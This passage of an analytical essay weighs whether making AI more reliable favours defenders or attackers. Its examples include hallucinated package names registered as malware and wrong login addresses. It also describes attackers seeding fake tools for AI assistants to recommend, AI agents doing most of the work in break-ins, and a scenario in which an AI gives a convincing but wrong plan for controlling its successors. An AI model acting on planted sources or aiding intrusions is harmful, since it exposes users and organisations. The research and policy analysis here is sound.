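In the longer run, defenders have their own advantage, because a flaw they fix is gone for everyone who updates. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found 271 vulnerabilities with an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, and argues that defects are finite and defenders can eventually find them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen, but doesn't take Mozilla's success as typical, since Mozilla had the model before most attackers could get anything like it. A commenter on Stenberg's post who works on HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, was more hopeful. The HAProxy team was fixing bugs more than ten years old, some of which attackers might have been saving until they became exploitable.

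Models improved in two ways at once here, and the improvements help different people. When a model stops inventing flaws, maintainers save hours per report, while an attacker saves only the small amount of computing needed to test a false lead on a private copy of the software. When a model finds more real flaws, both sides gain, and the attacker may be able to use them sooner. Better judgment about which bugs are exploitable would also help both, since curl's maintainers would get many fewer needless alarms and an attacker would know which five of 45 findings deserve attention.

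### Package names that do not exist

Hallucination can also create openings for attackers. Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Almost anyone can register an unused name, so a criminal can upload malicious code under a name that a model invented and wait for someone to install it.

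*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of models inventing package names. The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package the models mentioned. Of 2.23 million packages, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

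An attacker needs false package names that models will generate repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced such names, ten times each, and found that 43% of the names came back every time, while 39% never did. Three of the four models tested could also identify their own false names more than 75% of the time when asked directly. Those models had some of the information needed to give a warning but didn't use it while writing code.

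Newer models invent package names less often, but they have improved less than one might expect. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was at 4.8%, far below the open-source average of 2024, but the best commercial model of 2024 had already reached 3.6%. Commercial models became much better at programming over those two years but not much better at avoiding this error, so general progress evidently doesn't remove it by itself. The models had no way to look up packages during the tests, which did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

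All five models produced the same 104 made-up names, so an attacker who registered one could target customers of several AI companies. Churilov estimates that searching for such names would cost about $1,160, and registering them is free.

Criminals have nevertheless made little use of the opening so far. Of 2,282 names the models invented, 25 were registered within about six months, and Churilov confirmed malware in one of them. Researchers and defenders also reserve names, so some of the other registrations may be protective. A programmer who follows a false recommendation will usually just see the installation fail. At least 23 other names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed.

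Real cases suggest, but seldom prove, that attackers choose package names because AI models invent them. Durnas, in *What is Slopsquatting?*, describes a malicious npm package whose name is a shortened version of a real package's name. People were still downloading the malicious package 233 times a week in early February 2026. She acknowledges that nobody can prove the attacker chose the name because models suggest it. In August, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a campaign of nearly 800 malicious packages, but said only that their names "appear" to come from AI inventions or random misspellings.

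Harmless tests give stronger evidence that the method could work. In early 2024 a researcher uploaded an empty package under a name that models kept inventing, and people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months. In another case that Durnas describes, a model apparently invented the package "react-codeshift" while writing instructions for coding agents. Other people copied the instructions, and the name spread to 237 code repositories before a researcher at Durnas's company, Aikido, registered it in January 2026. The package then received a few downloads a day, apparently from AI agents following the instructions unsupervised.

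Besides packages, models make up web domains and accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub, as *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) describes. Outsiders can then register these invented names. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) asked six models who owned ten recent code repositories, and they named the wrong owner 92.4% of the time. Most of the errors concerned repositories created after the models' training data ended. More training can't teach a model about repositories that don't exist yet, but a model could look up the owners or respond that it can't identify them.

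### Wrong login addresses

People who don't write software face a similar risk when they ask a chatbot where to log in. Netcraft, which sells anti-phishing services, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands and described the test in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. The models suggested 131 web addresses, and Netcraft reports that the brands did not control 34% of them. Of the 97 domains behind those addresses, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

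None of the 33 wrong domains was a working phishing site when Netcraft checked, but a criminal could register one of the unused ones and put up a copy of the brand's login page. Customers of credit unions and regional banks were more exposed than those of global companies, probably because the training data contained less about small institutions. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025, so the rate of wrong domains may be quite different for current models.

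Giving a model a search engine prevents some hallucinations but gives attackers another opening. When Netcraft asked the AI search service Perplexity for the login page of the bank Wells Fargo, the first link led to a fake page on a free hosting site. Perplexity hadn't hallucinated the link, since the page existed. In another case, an attacker built a fake tool for the Solana cryptocurrency and promoted it through tutorials and dozens of code repositories, hoping that AI assistants would recommend it. Reducing hallucination doesn't protect users from planted material, because a model also has to judge whether its sources are trustworthy.

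When a model invents fewer names and addresses, though, honest users get almost all the benefit. Attackers who rely on the inventions lose potential victims. Those who use the same model to write malware gain a little convenience, since an error message would have alerted them to a missing package anyway. Few other improvements to a model favor honest users so strongly, but the benefit so far is modest because few attacks have been confirmed.

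### Why fraud and biology may differ

In security, who benefits from better reliability depends on which errors disappear. Defenders and ordinary users get nearly all the benefit when models stop inventing flaws, packages and addresses. Both defenders and attackers benefit when agents become more dependable at finding real flaws or working unsupervised, and attackers may benefit first.

Two features of software shape this result. Attackers and defenders can both test a suspected flaw on a private copy with little effort, so flaws that the AI makes up barely slow an attacker down. Defenders can also search their own code the same way an attacker would, and once they have written a fix, every user can install it.

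Fraud lacks the second feature, because no one can scan a population for gullible people and fix their gullibility. Rescorla traces fraud with cloned voices to the lack of any widely accepted way for people to prove their identity to one another online, a problem that a more truthful model does not solve. One part of the security evidence does apply to fraud, because a wrong login address gives fraudsters an opening, and correcting it protects bank customers without helping the fraudsters.

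Someone trying to make a biological weapon has no quick, private way to test for bad advice, so removing hallucinations could help them far more than it helps someone looking for flaws in a copy of curl. Defenders also can't run the same search and distribute a repair, as they can with software. Rescorla expects defense against biological weapons to depend largely on physical measures, such as restricting materials and detecting suspicious orders to laboratories, which a more truthful chatbot can't replace.

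## Arguments over giving reliability research priority

Work that stops models from inventing software flaws or package names helps honest users almost exclusively. But a funder with a limited budget who wants AI to go well also has to compare it with other uses of the money, such as screening the orders that DNA manufacturers receive. AI companies might also stop their models from inventing flaws without that funding, because their customers want them to.

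### Differential technological development

Many people who debate such choices start from differential technological development, which means reducing risk by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development*, recommend this approach to governments, charities and companies that fund research. It relies on the fact that some technologies reduce the dangers of others or replace them. *Differential technology development* cites low-emission technologies as a precedent. For example, cheap solar panels replace coal power, so people burn less coal if the panels arrive sooner.

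The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

A reliability research project deserves priority on these grounds if it helps protect people more than it helps harm them, if nobody else would have done it at about the same time, and if having the result earlier matters. Suppose better warnings would prevent 1,000 serious medical errors a year but add $10 million a year to losses from fraud. If companies would otherwise have developed the same warnings two months later, a charity that pays for them now prevents about 167 errors and adds about $1.7 million in fraud losses. If companies would have taken two years, the charity prevents 2,000 errors and adds $20 million in losses. A shorter lead reduces the benefit and the harm in the same proportion, so it can make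 a good project unimportant but not harmful on balance.

This arithmetic doesn't hold when the order of events has lasting effects. If defenders get two months to repair software before attackers can search it for flaws, the repairs last much longer than two months. Most arguments for prioritizing reliability research depend on cases like this.

### Convincing but wrong safety plans

In 2025 Abram Demski, who does mathematical research on AI alignment, argued that people worried about AI should help make its output more correct, even though this would also make AI more powerful. He started from a scenario by another alignment researcher, John Wentworth. A company asks its AI how to keep much more powerful successors under control. The AI isn't trying to deceive anyone, but it produces a plan that looks convincing and is wrong. The company adopts the plan, speeds up the AI's self-improvement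 and discovers the mistake too late. Wentworth considers this a more likely route to disaster than an AI that schemes against its developers.

Demski had encountered the problem on a small scale when he asked the models of the time for help with new mathematics. They wrote proofs that assumed what they were supposed to prove, and with each new model he took longer to find the flaws. Models have since become far better at mathematics, and a computer can now check a proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable check for a safety plan.

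Demski argues that an AI that gets safety wrong can still be good at improving AI, because a company can quickly test whether a change makes its model perform better and discard the changes that don't. The long-term effects of a change, including whether a safety measure will hold in a much more powerful system, are harder to test. Much of the work of making AI more powerful therefore resembles hacking a private copy of a program, where failures do little harm and are easy to notice, while much safety work resembles the pharmacist's. If Demski is right, unreliable assistants already speed up the work of making AI more powerful, and making them reliable would mainly speed up safety work.

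A commenter who tried to state Demski's case at its strongest suggested that the research might bring abilities that help safety forward by three days for every day it brought dangerous abilities forward. No measurement supports that ratio. Suppose safety researchers would otherwise be ready 100 days after the first dangerous systems appeared. At three to one, they would catch up once the research had brought those systems forward by 50 days, but legislators and anyone else whose work AI didn't speed up would have 50 fewer days to prepare. At one to one, the safety researchers would never catch up, and everybody would still lose time.

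Demski doubts such ratios measure what matters. He compares AI companies to a reckless teenager who keeps running near cliffs, and asks whether to give the teenager magic shoes that improve both speed and judgment. He would give them if they made the teenager more likely to reach adulthood, even if they also brought some dangers closer. He assumes the companies will race ahead anyway, and presents the argument as conjecture.

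### Speeding up particular uses

Other researchers favor improving AI at particular kinds of work instead of making it more reliable in general. Lukas Finnveden, who studies AI strategy, wants to improve AI's ability to find and convey the truth. He thinks most of the risk of AI seizing power comes from avoidable mistakes by people who underestimate the danger. He says his estimate of the risk would more than halve if people's beliefs about it were reasonable and well calibrated.

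He wants AI to become better at persuading people of true claims than at persuading them of claims whether or not they are true. The large persuasion experiments suggest that this won't happen by itself, since true and false claims changed opinions about equally well. He also wants AI to help people understand the world faster than it helps them build new technology.

Finnveden worries that many improvements will be obsolete within a couple of years. He therefore prefers problems that extra computing power won't solve and that companies have little reason to work on, which rules out making AI a better all-purpose agent. He suggests using forecasts that can be checked within a year to learn which kinds of argument tend to be right, before anyone relies on AI for longer forecasts that nobody can check in time. He also suggests having a team make an AI's advice as subtly misleading as it can,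 to see whether the recipients notice.

The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes slowing some kinds of AI development and speeding up others in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, an unfinished note published by his research organization, Forethought. He worries most about AI that can automate AI research, because progress could then become too fast for people to manage. He suggests giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs that aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. Companies could still train large models for other purposes. Governments would offer grants and prizes, and promise to buy the results, to encourage what he calls "artificial wisdom", such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning and help with negotiating treaties.

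MacAskill acknowledges that outsiders might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited work. Reliability makes this harder to prevent, because the dependable reasoning that makes a good policy adviser would also help an automated researcher. He thinks the benefits could justify a slightly higher risk from dangerous abilities.

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) make a similar case for AI tools that help people manage existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. The tools would forecast, check facts, help people negotiate and verify agreements, and address specific dangers, for example by detecting a new virus early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect markets to supply many such tools eventually, and think outside effort might speed up the most profitable ones by only weeks or months. Even that could matter if it brought a protective tool into use before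 the danger it addresses. They recommend that about 30% of people working on existential risk focus on such tools now. A reader who liked the idea suggested 5%, partly because politicians and businesses would pay for better forecasts and negotiations anyway.

These tools might also speed up AI in general. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) replies that some of them, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to AI progress. That reply doesn't cover reliability in general, because making agents dependable over long programming tasks is close to the core of AI progress and would bring the ability that most worries MacAskill nearer.

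### Whether correct understanding is the bottleneck

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, rejects Demski's starting point because he sees no real difference between an AI that produces convincing errors and one that doesn't work very well. He thinks the main thing missing for dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the ability to form a correct and coherent understanding of any complex subject. Demski wants to improve almost the same ability. Byrnes therefore puts the ratio at one to one and likens the proposal to building extraordinarily powerful AI to work out how to make powerful AI safe.

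Byrnes also questions whether getting this ability earlier would help. He argues that superintelligence will need it, so the world will eventually get its harms and benefits anyway. Earlier arrival helps safety researchers only if it gives them more time with the improved AI before superintelligence follows. That would require another obstacle to superintelligence that exists now but will weaken later, most obviously a shortage of computing power. Byrnes thinks the world already has far more computing power than superintelligence needs, though he acknowledges that many people disagree.

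He adds that a company might build an AI's successors even if the AI honestly answered "I don't know" when asked how to control them. Demski concedes that his case partly depends on whether companies would heed such an answer. He agrees that if they would ignore it, sharing almost any research that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

Demski's main reply concerns abilities that fail abruptly. A model that extrapolates poorly may be excellent at every task people can easily test and useless at slightly harder ones. People see the good results and assume the harder tasks will go well too, and a model that can't detect its own blind spots won't correct that assumption. If the model extrapolated better, its performance would decline gradually, giving people some warning. Demski accepts that such a model would also gain abilities faster.

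A developer can respond to an abrupt limit by raising it so that the model succeeds at more tasks, and Byrnes's one-to-one ratio is hard to dispute for that approach. The developer could instead train the model to recognize and flag tasks beyond the limit. That could prevent the disaster in Wentworth's scenario without making the model much more capable, and on benchmarks, models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they abstain. But those benchmarks use factual questions with known answers. A developer training a model to recognize a bad safety plan would have few examples with known outcomes to use.

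Demski's most detailed example of the first kind is an imagined method that makes a model use everything it knows wherever it is relevant. He thinks the inventor should publish it. One commenter objected that the method was too close to the core of AI's abilities to publish and suggested sharing it privately, perhaps with the leading companies once they were seriously trying to align very powerful systems. Demski answered that outsiders would find it increasingly hard to influence those companies, so waiting could mean having no effect.

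### What companies would do anyway

Companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI reliable, so a charity that joins them may add little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that AI systems generally became more reliable over the preceding year and that companies deployed them much more widely as a result. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that fixing hallucinations would be lucrative and that many people are working on it.

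This objection is strongest for improvements that customers notice, such as an agent finishing more of its tasks. It is weaker for warnings about possible errors, because customers can't easily tell which of two models is better at detecting its own mistakes. Agents on Princeton University's tracker had not improved at detecting their mistakes as they became more accurate, which suggests that companies had put less effort into this or had found it harder.

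An outsider may achieve more by measuring reliability than by trying to improve it directly. The best score on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers, rose steeply within a year of its launch. Companies may already have been working on the problem, but if the benchmark prompted some of this work, a small testing company redirected research budgets much larger than its own. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend benchmarks to speed up the development of useful tools, and they prefer those where raising the score improves other abilities least.

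Protective work outside AI companies attracts much less money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody has much reason to pay for making society more resilient, because everybody shares the benefits. The UK's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Another million would therefore probably make more difference if spent on resilience than on reliability, unless it funded reliability work that companies neglect.

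Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement also gives a reason not to want reliability to improve quickly. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* argues that hallucinations keep AI from major scientific breakthroughs, because work like designing a moon rocket takes long chains of thought with very few errors. Reliability problems could hold AI back for years, or they could be the last obstacle, so that one clever fix takes AI past a critical threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict which. Since the supplement appeared, reliability has improved over many successive models rather than through a single fix, so a sudden jump now looks somewhat less likely. Gradual improvement could still take AI past the threshold, because small gains in accuracy per step make much longer tasks possible.

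This worry and the commercial objection partly weaken each other. If companies will soon fix the errors anyway, a charity delays dangerous AI very little by staying out of the work.

### A stricter standard for safety research

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives researchers a checklist for judging whether a project improves the balance between safety and general ability, not just whether it helps safety. Several questions concern "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI more capable overall. One is whether the work advances broad goals such as prediction, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions. Another is whether it makes AI safer only along with, or as a result of, advancing other abilities. Each "yes" counts against the project, though not decisively.

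Training agents to complete long tasks consistently would do badly on this checklist because it directly improves planning, while training a model to admit ignorance would do better. The checklist would also count against the forecasting tools that Finnveden and MacAskill want, because it lists general prediction among the abilities that safety research should avoid advancing.

The disagreement comes from different views of what safety work lacks. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* argues that rapid progress in machine learning has already given safety researchers plenty to pursue, so they don't need to advance AI further. MacAskill expects AI to start changing the world faster than unaided people can follow, so decision-makers would need better AI advice before the most dangerous systems arrive. The paper's argument seems right for problems that researchers can study with existing models,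 but it is less convincing for decisions that governments may have to make within weeks.

### Whether faster progress favors the safer side

All these arguments treat faster general progress as a drawback. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, by the economist Clancy (2024), examines whether faster science is worth the risk that someone will use it to engineer a deadly virus. It describes conditions under which faster progress would improve protection.

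In his model, the number of technological capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year. A share *s* of them is protective and a share *o* is offensive. Only small groups want to attack, and large organizations such as governments can afford each new technology *T* years before small groups can. After *t* years, large organizations have (1 + *g*)^*t* times the original number of capabilities, while small groups have (1 + *g*)^(*t* − *T*) times that number. The ratio of protective capabilities in the hands of large organizations to offensive ones in the hands of small groups is therefore

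*s*(1 + *g*)^*T* / *o*

This ratio rises with *g* because a lead of a given number of years covers more progress when progress is faster. If *s* and *o* are equal and the lead is ten years, defenders have 22% more capabilities than attackers when progress is 2% a year, and 48% more when it is 4%. Faster progress raises the ratio even if science produces far more offensive than protective technology, although attackers may still be ahead in that case.

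Clancy then supposes that AI gives small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities that only large organizations would otherwise have. The ratio becomes

*s* / (*o*[*x* + (1 − *x*)/(1 + *g*)^*T*])

(The published formula has a 1 in place of the first *x*, apparently by mistake.) The table shows the result for a ten-year lead when *s* equals *o*.

| Share of the extra capabilities that AI gives small groups | Ratio at 2% growth | Ratio at 4% growth |
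|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Half | 1.10 | 1.19 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The assumption that large organizations get new technology first fails if attackers and defenders use the same model at the same time, and faster progress then gives neither side an advantage. Anyone can subscribe to most commercial models on the day of release, and one activist working alone used them to break into at least 14 organizations. The assumption that only small groups attack is also doubtful, since governments have used AI for espionage. When the attacker is a government, getting the technology first may help the attacker instead of the defender.

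Clancy found the effect small even for science in general. He estimated that the improvements behind an extra year's worth of scientific progress might cut the annual risk by 0.26%. But that progress would also make the dangerous period start a year earlier, so the annual risk would have to fall by about 2% to reduce the overall risk of extinction. The 2% figure implies that the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average, so one more year adds about a fiftieth to the total risk. Anyone justifying reliability research by the general progress it brings would have to show a much larger effect.

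### Attackers, defenders and the alternatives

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. In computer security, it concludes that the balance depends partly on choices about model access, research funding and deployment standards. In biology, it cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it.

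The February 2026 report found that autonomous cyberattacks had remained limited because AI systems couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By September, Anthropic was describing break-ins in which AI agents did nearly all the work, so unreliability was already providing less protection against attacks. Research that makes agents more reliable over long tasks would weaken that protection further.

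Critical services need AI tools they can rely on, but according to the report, the lack of a standard method for assuring the tools' quality makes them hard to adopt. A power company needs evidence of how often a tool fails before connecting it to the grid's computers, whereas an intruder can just try it. Research on how to measure and certify reliability should therefore favor defenders more than research that raises reliability for everyone would. It would also help Utah's regulators establish whether an AI prescriber is safe enough.

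Access may matter more than either kind of research. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI technology is largely neutral between attack and defense, and that the outcome depends on factors such as who can use a system, how its developer releases it and what safeguards it has. A developer can restrict its strongest security tools to vetted organizations or give defenders a new model before everyone else. Either measure creates the lead that Clancy's model requires. Neither requires anyone to separate reliability from general ability, and repairs that defenders make during the lead remain useful after it ends. But attackers can turn to freely downloadable models, and Corsi and colleagues point out that restrictions can also slow the spread of defensive uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns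 that countries can lose access to frontier AI that they rely on for defense, and that poorly funded organizations with old systems face stronger attackers but can't adopt AI defenses. Early access does little for such an organization if nobody there can check the model's output, so it would still need a more reliable tool.
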